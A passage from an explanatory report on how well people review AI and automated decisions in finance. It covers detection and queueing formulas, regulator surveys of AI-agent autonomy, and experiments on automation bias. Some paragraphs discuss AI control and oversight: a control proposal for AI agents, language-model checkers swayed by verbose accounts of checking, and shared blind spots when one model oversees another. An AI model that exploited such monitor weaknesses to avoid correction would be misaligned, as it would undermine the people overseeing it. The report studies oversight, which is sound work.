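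The ranked plan depends on knowing where the errors are. If the bank ranks cases by the software's confidence score, lowest first, errors with high scores go to the bottom of the list and nobody checks them.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI-guided review of food benefit cases in the United States. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their accuracy target. Perfect flagging raised that to 21, but adding ordinary review to the weaker flagging raised it to 25, partly because reviewers could find errors in cases the AI hadn't flagged. The extra review takes staff time, but the result is a good argument for keeping some random checks alongside the AI's ranking, even though they catch few errors per hour.

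### Why a small sample can find a repeated fault

Random checks have another use. Software often makes the same mistake many times, for example by misreading one employer's payslips. Suppose such a fault affects 1% of cases, or 100 a day. Each randomly chosen review then has a 0.7% chance of catching it (1% × 70%), and the chance of at least one catch in 630 reviews is

1 − (1 − 0.007)^630 ≈ 99%

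The team should catch about four of the 100 cases on an average day, which does little for the customers in the other 96. But if someone finds the cause, the bank can fix the software and reopen the earlier cases.

Reviewers may still miss the pattern, because the work is spread across 12 people. On an average day, there is a roughly even chance that no reviewer catches more than one of these cases, and each reviewer may correct a payslip and move on. The bank needs to record why reviewers changed each decision, and someone needs to read those records together.

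Identical faults tend to be visible or invisible together, so if the summary screen doesn't show the payslip, reviewers who glance at all 10,000 cases will miss this fault in all 100 cases that have it. They would also be almost certain to catch the fault if each of the 100 cases had an independent 10% chance of detection.

Rarer faults take longer to find. If a fault affects 0.1% of cases, reviewers have about a 36% chance of catching it on any given day, so the first catch takes about three days on average. Showing that errors are rare is also slow. Lijo uses a standard rule that an auditor needs about 3/q error-free reviews to be 95% confident that the error rate is below q. For a rate of 0.1%, that means 3,000 error-free reviews, or nearly five days of the whole team's work. The rule also assumes that reviewers miss nothing.

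### Waiting for a reviewer

When a decision can't take effect without approval, a shortage of reviewers also causes delay. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory for the average wait before a review begins:

wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + v²)/2 × s

Here u is the share of review capacity in use, s is the average review time, and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The first part of the formula, u/(1 − u), causes most of the delay. It equals 1 when reviewers are busy half the time, 9 when they are busy 90% of the time, and 99 when they are busy 99% of the time.

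This formula treats the whole team as one reviewer. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, gives a version for several people who share a queue. That version divides the chance that everyone is busy by the difference between the team's maximum completion rate and the rate at which cases arrive. The table uses both formulas to calculate long-run average waits for 8-minute reviews, with cases arriving at random and v equal to 1.

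| Capacity in use | Cases a day for the team | Wait with 12 reviewers sharing a queue | Wait with one reviewer working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 504 | 1 minute | 32 minutes |
| 90% | 567 | 4 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 95% | 599 | 11 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 624 | 64 minutes | 13 hours |

When reviewers go from being busy 90% of the time to 99%, the team handles 10% more cases, but the wait becomes about 15 times as long. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. A manager who wants every reviewer busy all day must therefore accept very long waits or hope that reviewers hurry. Sharing a queue shortens waits a great deal, but the last column still applies to cases that only one specialist can approve.

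Software that reduces the average work per case can still make waits longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average from 60 minutes to 51, but a few missed errors come back and take hours to repair, delaying the cases behind them. Waits are longer with the AI unless the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

The model also shows why even a sensible reviewer checks less under pressure. Each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so it makes sense to open only the riskier ones. When risky drafts became more common, the risk at which a draft was worth checking rose from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers in the model let more doubtful work through because the queue makes their time more valuable, not because they are lazy or too trusting.

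How much a wait matters depends on what happens in the meantime. A loan application can usually wait an hour. For an AI agent's actions, Besanson argues that a human check is too slow if the wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. The action should then fail by default. If actions go ahead when nobody answers, they go unchecked when the team is busiest.

### Losses before a stop

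Some systems act without waiting for approval, and people can only halt them. The loss up to that point is

loss before a stop = g × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where g is the loss per minute, t₁ is the time it takes to notice the problem, t₂ is the time it takes to decide what to do and t₃ is the time it takes to halt the system. Suppose a trading program loses $50,000 a minute. Staff notice after 4 minutes, spend 10 minutes deciding whether the trades are really wrong, and need 1 minute to switch the program off. The firm loses $750,000. A switch that worked instantly would save $50,000, while halving the time for the decision would save $250,000. Firms that buy a faster switch may be improving the wrong part.

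The formula also works for slower harm. If the payslip fault causes 100 wrong refusals a day, and the bank takes three days to notice it, two to agree on the cause and one to switch the software off, the bank wrongly refuses 600 applicants.

The loss rate is the least reliable part of the formula, because losses may speed up while people are still talking. Halting a program may not stop the losses either, because what it has already bought can keep falling in price.

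### Seeing an error and being willing to object

The detection rate used so far combines how well a reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones with how readily the reviewer objects. A firm would want to know these separately, and signal detection theory separates them. Psychologists use the theory to study tasks such as finding a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI.

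Let H be the share of wrong decisions to which a reviewer objects, which is the detection rate again, and let F be the share of correct decisions to which the same reviewer objects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the two standard measures:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ (distinct from the detection rate d) means the reviewer is better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting.

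The next table shows three invented reviewers. Two have the same sensitivity, about 2.2, and the third approves everything. Each examines the 630 random cases, which contain about 13 errors, and every objection changes the decision.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions objected to | 70% | 44% | 0% |
| Correct decisions objected to | 5% | 1% | 0% |
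| Errors caught | about 9 | about 6 | 0 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | about 31 | about 6 | 0 |
| Final decisions that are right | 94.5% | 97.9% | 98.0% |

In the last row, the reviewer who does nothing has the highest accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure of review when errors are rare, because reviewers have many more chances to overturn a correct decision than to catch a wrong one. It also counts every mistake equally. Reviewer A might still be the best choice if a missed error means a customer loses a house and a false objection means a second look at the file.

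*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the point at which an objection becomes worthwhile. In simplified form, the evidence must be at least this many times more likely to appear in a wrong decision than in a correct one:

(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

If 2% of decisions are wrong, and overturning a correct decision is as harmful as approving a wrong one, overturning is justified only when the reviewer's evidence is more than 49 times as likely to appear for a wrong decision as for a correct one. In the ranked group, where 100 of the 630 decisions are wrong, that threshold falls to 5.3. Ranking therefore saves time and also makes moderate doubts worth acting on.

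People change how readily they report errors when errors become rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets barely changed. The true shift may be smaller, since the less precise studies tended to find the largest effects. The shift was also larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, so it may be smaller in finance, where reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback. Reading a loan file also differs from searching a picture, so although the direction of the effect seems well established, its size in a bank is a guess. Compliance teams also have to deal with the false alarms that come with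 rare events, which are a separate problem.

A firm trying to improve its reviewers needs different remedies for low sensitivity and a high criterion. A reviewer who never sees the payslip lacks sensitivity, and telling them to be more sceptical will make them object to more good decisions as well as more bad ones. If a reviewer sees the problem but fears blame for a wrong override, their criterion is high, and better documents won't change that.

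AI systems that check other AI systems can have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to approve or reject restaurant recommendations, and always showed them the evidence of any error. The models caught nearly every planted error. But as the accounts of how carefully someone had checked the recommendations grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct ones to rejecting 96%, a failure that a firm would miss if it counted only caught errors.

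### Where the formulas fail

The formula for missed errors counts a wrongly refused $200 credit limit and a wrongly refused mortgage as one error each. It also ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. A firm can fix both problems by including the cost of each mistake in the formula, if it can agree on those costs.

The way reviewers respond to the software is harder to account for. In the formula, halving the error rate halves the missed errors, but that holds only if people keep checking as carefully as before. In Lijo's model, a worker who weighs checking time against the harm from mistakes checks less as the software improves. The work gets faster, but the rate of missed errors stays the same until the software is so good that checking is no longer worth the time.

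A worker who trusts the software too much does worse. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short briefs on companges' financial filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it is weak evidence of how strongly people would react.

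Human review fails most seriously when the reviewer and the software are wrong about the same cases. The detection rate in the formula therefore has to be the rate for the errors this software makes. A reviewer may do well on a test full of typing mistakes and still miss a forged payslip that the software accepted. Suppose forged payslips cause half of the 100 errors in the ranked group, and reviewers catch none of those but 70% of the rest. The number caught falls from 70 to 35, and the bank's ordinary records will not show the drop.

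*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an example from medicine with invented figures. A doctor working alone is wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. The doctor therefore errs in one in five of the cases that the model gets wrong, and is a weaker check than the overall error rate of 9.5% suggests. Real errors can also coincide, because some cases are harder for everyone. The paper cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than chance would predict.

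They suggest measuring the overlap before adopting a system. People decide a set of cases without seeing the model's answers, the model decides the same cases, and someone with reliable evidence scores both. A lender could do this for misread income, but would struggle with refused loans because it never sees their outcomes.

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how the firm combines the reviewers' opinions. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and taking the majority view of several students increased the share missed. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 35% of the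 time. Letting any one objection stop the decision would catch 78% of errors, but it would also stop many more sound decisions. Neither figure holds if all three reviewers trust the same misleading summary.

As a check on an AI model's decisions, a second model may add less than a person. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models on 999 images in a study of fake legal evidence. On a scale where 1 means that two judges are right and wrong on exactly the same images, pairs of models scored 0.66 to 0.84, while pairings of people with models scored 0.26 to 0.34. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that choosing a checker from a different model family made errors less correlated but did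 not remove the shared blind spot. Even a human reviewer who makes more mistakes than the second model could therefore catch errors that it misses, provided the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the software's answer.

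## What firms and regulators report in surveys

The formulas in the previous section need figures that only firms can supply, such as how many decisions their software makes and how many of those decisions people examine. Regulators and researchers have surveyed financial firms about their use of AI. The answers show reasonably well where firms use AI and how much freedom they say they allow it, but they reveal much less about whether anyone catches its mistakes.

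### AI agents in UK finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers, published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, but only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about AI agents.

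Of the 196 firms, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in 2022. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because, as the regulators warn, the survey's respondents and scope changed.

Among the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% have deployed agents and another 14% plan to do so within a year. Firms could report more than one level of independence for their agents. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what each level means for a reviewer.

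| What the agents do | Share of firms | Does a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | Yes, at least formally |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Not necessarily |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | Only certain actions |
| Start and carry out actions with broad autonomy | 2% | Rarely, if at all |

Press coverage focused on the 2%, or about two of the 105 firms. Even if the firms had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to about 7%. The 46% matters more for human review because an agent that acts within rules does not have to wait for a person to approve each action. Firms may therefore have gone without such approval far more often than the 2% suggests.

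However, most of these agents do fairly low-stakes work. Productivity and coding agents are the most common. Only 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% counting those that plan to. No more than 9% use agents, or expect to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes.

The agent figures also leave out most of the automation described so far, because credit scores that lead to refusals and fixed rules that reject medical bills are not agents. A lender could automate nearly all its loans, as Upstart does in the United States, and truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents.

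Percentages of firms also count a small broker the same as a large bank. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the survey, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. If the two firms with broadly autonomous agents are among those ten, their agents could handle a lot of business.

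The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that software made decisions fully autonomously in 2% of AI uses across 118 firms. About 55% of uses involved at least some automated decision-making, and firms had designed 24% of those to bring in a person for critical or ambiguous decisions. The 2% in the newer edition is a share of firms, not uses, so the matching figures do not show that autonomy stayed the same over the two years.

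### Why another survey found 93%

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published a survey that seems to contradict the British one. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, 62% of the financial firms surveyed had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy.

A breakdown from Cognetryx, a technology vendor, appears to come from the same survey and explains most of the difference. In it, 7% of firms keep a person in every decision, 55% allow limited autonomy with active human oversight, 33% let agents act alone within set limits, and 5% allow high autonomy. The last three groups add up to 93%.

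If the breakdown does belong to that survey, 5% of the 62% of firms with agents allow high autonomy. That is about 3% of all respondents, close to the British figure of 2%. The two surveys therefore have similar results for the most independent agents, and their headline figures differ because one includes any degree of autonomy and the other only the broadest kind.

Cognetryx also calls the 55% group "human-in-the-loop", although a separate group keeps a person in every decision. Only the 7% clearly meet the stricter definition used here. A bank that tells its board it has a human in the loop could be in either group.

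### Software from outside suppliers

A firm that buys its software may not know enough about it to tell reviewers what to look for. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. For systems that firms rated "high materiality", the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

In the 2024 survey, materiality meant the impact of an AI use, judged by measures such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. A tool that wrongly refuses a few hundred small loans might not rate highly, even if those loans matter a great deal to the applicants. High-materiality systems are the ones whose failure firms expect to matter most, but they made up only about 7% of the 2026 total, so the 53% amounts to less than 4% of all reported systems.

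According to Wraight, only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the systems they buy, compared with 77% for the systems they build. Most firms (81%) rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts. When asked about difficulties, 54% said they had trouble applying model risk management to suppliers' models, and 49% had trouble overseeing systems that outsiders provide or heavily influence.

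These figures cannot show whether firms understand their systems better or worse than before. In 2024, 34% of firms claimed "complete understanding" of their AI and 46% only "partial understanding", but the question did not separate bought systems from those built in-house. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. Suppliers provided 64% of the AI used in risk and compliance that year, which probably includes money-laundering checks.

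The gap in knowledge makes a reviewer's job harder. A loan officer can ask the bank's own modellers why an applicant scored badly if they built the score, but if a supplier built it, nobody at the bank may know. German banks that used SCHUFA's scores were in this position. A contract can promise that a model performs well on average without helping the officer understand a particular applicant's score.

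If several banks buy the same model from a supplier and the model misreads one employer's payslips, each bank's reviewers see only some of the mistakes. One bank may find the fault and correct its own files while the others keep relying on the misread payslips, unless it tells the supplier and the supplier tells the other banks.

DIGIT reports that the three largest providers account for 79% of surveyed firms' cloud and computing relationships. This is good evidence that an outage could hit many firms at once, but weaker evidence that they would all misjudge the same customer. Firms expect the problem to grow, with 40% rating dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern now and 63% expecting to do so within one to three years.

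### Worries about losing oversight

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge's business school, ran a broader survey between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The 628 organisations that completed online questionnaires were 203 fintechs (newer, technology-based financial companies), 149 traditional institutions, 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other regulators.

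Of the 352 financial firms surveyed, 52% were adopting agentic AI. More than half of those were still running pilots, and 23% of all the firms surveyed had moved beyond them. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%).

This does not necessarily conflict with the 80% in the UK. The Cambridge answers are at least nine months older than the UK report, and the firms are quite different. More than a third of the Cambridge firms have 50 employees or fewer, and 58% are based in emerging or developing economies. Firms chose whether to take part, and partner organisations and LinkedIn helped distribute the survey, so firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

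When the survey asked about risks, 60% of traditional institutions chose "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting" as a leading concern, compared with 42% of regulators. The share across all financial firms was 55%, which implies that around half of fintechs chose it. "Collective forgetting" presumably means that staff lose the knowledge they would need to do or check the work without the software.

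Banks may see the danger more clearly than their supervisors do, since banks employ the reviewers. But the gap may also reflect different priorities. Respondents chose from a list of 22 risks, and regulators put more weight on others, such as cyber and operational resilience, which 59% of them selected against 46% of firms. The 60% figure measures concern about losing oversight, not whether firms have lost it, and it does not separate fear of weak review today from fear that skills will fade later.

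Other answers are somewhat at odds with that concern. Only 37% of firms were worried about being unable to explain their models, although people can hardly oversee a model whose results they cannot explain. Half of firms had adopted methods for explaining AI, while 79% of regulators called explainability critical or important to their objectives. About two-thirds of firms were not monitoring their AI for bias or discrimination.

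Firms and regulators also disagree about who should answer for mistakes. While 38% of regulators would place the main responsibility on the financial institution, 18% of firms would do so. Firms most often preferred to assign responsibility case by case. An institution that signs off a supplier's output may therefore believe it has accepted less responsibility than its regulator thinks it has.

### What insurers and banks told the Bank of England

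Insurers appear to use AI at least as widely as banks. In the 2024 UK survey, 18 of 19 insurers used it. This was the highest share of any sector (95%), though the sample was small. General insurance was also among the areas with the most high-materiality uses. The published totals do not separate claims from pricing or fraud detection, so they do not show how often software decides whether to pay a claim.

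Insurers and banks spoke more candidly than in surveys at three roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025. One was with insurers, one with the largest global banks, and one with newer UK banks and larger banks that focus on the UK. Officials from the FCA and the Treasury observed. The Bank's summary does not attribute remarks to particular firms.

Several participants said that their traditional way of validating models could not continue unchanged as generative AI and agents spread. Validators have tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but participants considered this neither practical nor fully effective for very complex models. They also said that the rise of agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do.

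This evidence is useful because the doubts came from firms that rely on human approval. It is also limited, since "several" could mean four people or fifteen, and firms that want to deploy agents faster have an interest in arguing that human approval is outdated. The participants were not asking for stricter rules, and most saw no need yet for detailed guidance specific to AI.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has since expressed much the same view of human approval. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated governance may be needed.

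### Are firms cautious, or is oversight a label?

One can read these surveys as evidence of restraint. Few UK firms plan to let agents trade, make payments or approve customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on the Financial Times. Participants at the roundtables said that risk teams' caution about AI was delaying some projects, and disagreed about whether that much caution was necessary. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still thinks the use of agents in systemically important functions is limited.

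In the full UK survey, 94% of firms have company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. The "decision support" category is also broad. A bank whose loan officers confirm refusals after 30 seconds could in good faith report its system as decision support, because its officers formally make the decisions. The EU's highest court rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA.

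Both readings can be true of the same firm. The evidence that firms are holding agents back from trades and payments is fairly good, since several sources agree and the figures for planned use are also low. But keeping a person in charge only settles who has authority, and does not give that person more time or better information. Caution about agents may even increase the number of recommendations that people have to approve.

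The survey categories can also make the weaker arrangement look safer. The bank in the previous section makes 10,000 decisions a day. On the assumptions used there, if its reviewers glance at all of them, they catch 20 errors a day, and the bank can report that people make every decision. If they examine only the 630 riskiest and let the rest take effect, they catch 70 errors a day, but the bank has to report that software acts within rules.

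Firms also have reasons to choose the more reassuring answer. The Bank and the FCA regulate the firms they survey, and in the 2024 report they thank those firms' supervisors for their support. The report contains only anonymous totals, but a firm may still hesitate to tell its regulator that nobody is really in control. This can affect the results even if every firm answers honestly, because the terms "conditional" and "broad" autonomy leave plenty of room for judgment.

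The figures may also go out of date quickly. In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank wrote that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had shown how hard they were to control. A firm that gave its agents narrow permissions when it completed the survey may have widened them since.

### Review time, overrides and errors caught

None of the survey figures above measures how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they change the result, or what share of wrong decisions they catch. With those three numbers, one could begin to tell whether reviewers check decisions carefully or just sign them.

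Review time should be the easiest measure to collect. Many firms could probably extract it from their review software's logs, and a survey could ask for the median time per case and the number of cases per reviewer per day. The mean would be less helpful, because a few hour-long investigations can hide thousands of ten-second approvals.

Firms could also count overrides, but a regulator would need to know which ones were right. The count would be more useful if the regulator also asked how many overrides the firm later checked and how many of those improved the decision.

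The share of errors that reviewers catch, or their detection rate, is the hardest measure to obtain, because a firm has to know which decisions were wrong. In the 2024 UK survey, 88% of firms using AI monitored similar measures for their software, such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a model finds, such as the share of frauds that a fraud filter flags. The survey gives no comparable figure for reviewers' detection rates.

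Many firms may be unable to show how accurate their human reviewers are. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large institutions, found it difficult to measure even the value of their AI. A regulator could start by asking whether a firm has ever tested its reviewers on cases where the firm already knew the right answer.

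## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

The surveys do not report detection rates, but researchers can measure them in experiments. They give people machine recommendations, including some that are wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones people reject. A few of these experiments involved bankers, fraud analysts or other professionals. Many others used students, or people paid a pound or two to do short online tasks.

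### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The recruiters chose whom to hire.

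The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. Each had received money worth about €4.30, invested it in a project that tripled it, and decided how much to return to the lender. A banker's pay rose with the amount that one of their chosen applicants had returned. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved many sums in five minutes.

One group chose without help. Another saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The third had a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

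Participants followed the advice only weakly. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following either AI's advice, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

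Participants followed the AI too little to benefit from its predictions, but enough to pick up the generic AI's bias. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants.

The researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. The Commission's summaries differ in emphasis. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both descriptions fit the data, because people can fail to notice a slight influence on each choice that still changes who gets loans overall.

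The experiment shows that a low rate of agreement is poor evidence of independent judgment. It does not give a detection rate, because choosing one applicant over another was not in itself an error. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and said they rarely learned whether decisions made with its help had been right.

### What changed after the early experiments

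In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen studied how people use risk scores when predicting whether criminal defendants will miss their court date or be arrested before trial. They soon added a lending version, in which online workers predicted whether loan applicants would default. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, and afterwards judged how well they and the score had done. The scores improved predictions on average, but participants were poor judges of both their own performance and the score's. The score also affected their predictions differently depending on the defendant's race.

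In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) found that a score can also change how heavily people weigh risk against other aims. A loan officer who sees a default score on every file might become more cautious about lending, even though the bank's policy hasn't changed.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment, this time with professionals, supports the early finding that advice can shift outcomes between groups. Later work has raised more doubt about how general automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on their usual kind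 of work. Three studies did find some bias among such experts, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

Wrong recommendations can mislead experts too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong label without reasoning, tutors got 66% of those questions wrong and online workers 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. A fluent argument may therefore reduce the advantage of experience, which is a concern for compliance analysts who read narratives drafted by language models.

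### Agreement, accuracy and caught errors

Researchers may report how often people agree with the machine, how accurate their final answers are, or their detection rate, and these measures are easy to confuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show how right or wrong advice changed what people did. Many researchers instead report "over-reliance", which *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. For yes-or-no decisions, over-reliance is 100% minus the detection rate.

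*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why these need to be separated. The relevant part of the experiment used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and was mostly wrong. Some participants received "top-2 assistance", in which the AI offers its two most likely answers. They followed the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. On the d′ scale described earlier, their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones was only about 0.5, far below the 2.2 assumed for the invented reviewers.

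Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. A bank can deal with this by letting reviewers flag a suggestion that looks wrong and having someone else settle the case.

A low rate of automation bias may also depend on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, their estimate crossed a 25% threshold to match the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper divides 38 by 560 to report a bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right, so the experts must have been misled in more than 7% of the cases in which it was wrong.

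### Errors people catch and errors they miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to ordinary document checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, they asked 2,784 online workers to check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value supposedly produced by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the values themselves so that they could plant errors seen in real language-model output. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

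How often people caught an error depended heavily on what kind it was:

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real number taken from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions given in the instructions | 31% |

Participants only had to compare the value with the table to catch the first two kinds of error. They had to apply a rule to catch the last kind, though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A lender's reviewers might similarly notice that the software misread a salary but miss that it counted overtime the lender's policy excludes. One table had a correct value that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two methods of reporting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rules can introduce errors as well as miss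 them.

Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each later table. Their detection rates were well above the 10% assumed earlier for a 30-second glance, but errors were easier to catch in the experiment because all the evidence was on one screen and more than half of the scored values were wrong. Participants also spent about the same time on wrong values as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a manager could not have used the time spent on a case to find the errors.

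People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes, so it would be rash to hire reviewers for their scepticism.

### When people improved on the machine

The most encouraging result comes from debt collection. If a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, a US court can rule for the creditor by default after staff check that the paperwork meets certain requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that assesses whether the paperwork meets each requirement and cites the passages that support its answer. It runs on GPT-4.1, an older language model.

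Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and were randomly assigned to review 12 real cases with or without the assistant, with up to 10 minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, averaged across the seven requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Average accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together.

The table covers the five requirements for which some cases had defects.

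| What students checked | Cases with a defect | Accuracy: students, AI, both | Defects found: students, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 32 | 78%, 87%, 88% | 91%, 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85%, 89%, 92% | 68%, 63% |
| Creditor asks for no more than in the original complaint | 18 | 90%, 93%, 91% | 61%, 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86%, 94%, 95% | 79%, 86% |
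| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 88%, 92%, 93% | 50%, 50% |

Where creditors had asked for too much, the assistant helped students find 94% of the defects instead of 61%, but accuracy rose by only one point because students also rejected more requests that had no defects. For the debtor's address, accuracy rose by seven points, although students found a slightly smaller share of the defects. Apart from the rise to 94%, the differences in defects found amount to one or two cases each.

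Most of the improvement came from the assistant, which was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, they caught most of its mistakes, so they were not simply accepting everything. The website marked unanswered requirements as satisfied when time ran out, so slower reviewers could be counted as missing defects they never reached. This may have exaggerated the assistant's benefit.

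It helped that the questions had factual answers and that students worked from a checklist. The assistant also pointed to the exact line in files that averaged 55 pages, so checking an answer was much quicker than finding it. Judging whether a customer's cash deposits are suspicious has fewer of these advantages because no single line in the file answers the question.

The comparison with the real court is perhaps more important than the one between the two groups. Court staff in Los Angeles average about four minutes per case. The court granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Unaided students rejected 73% of cases with such defects, and students with the assistant rejected 82%. The numbers are small and the students inexperienced, but time and a checklist may have improved detection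 more than the AI did.

### Explanations

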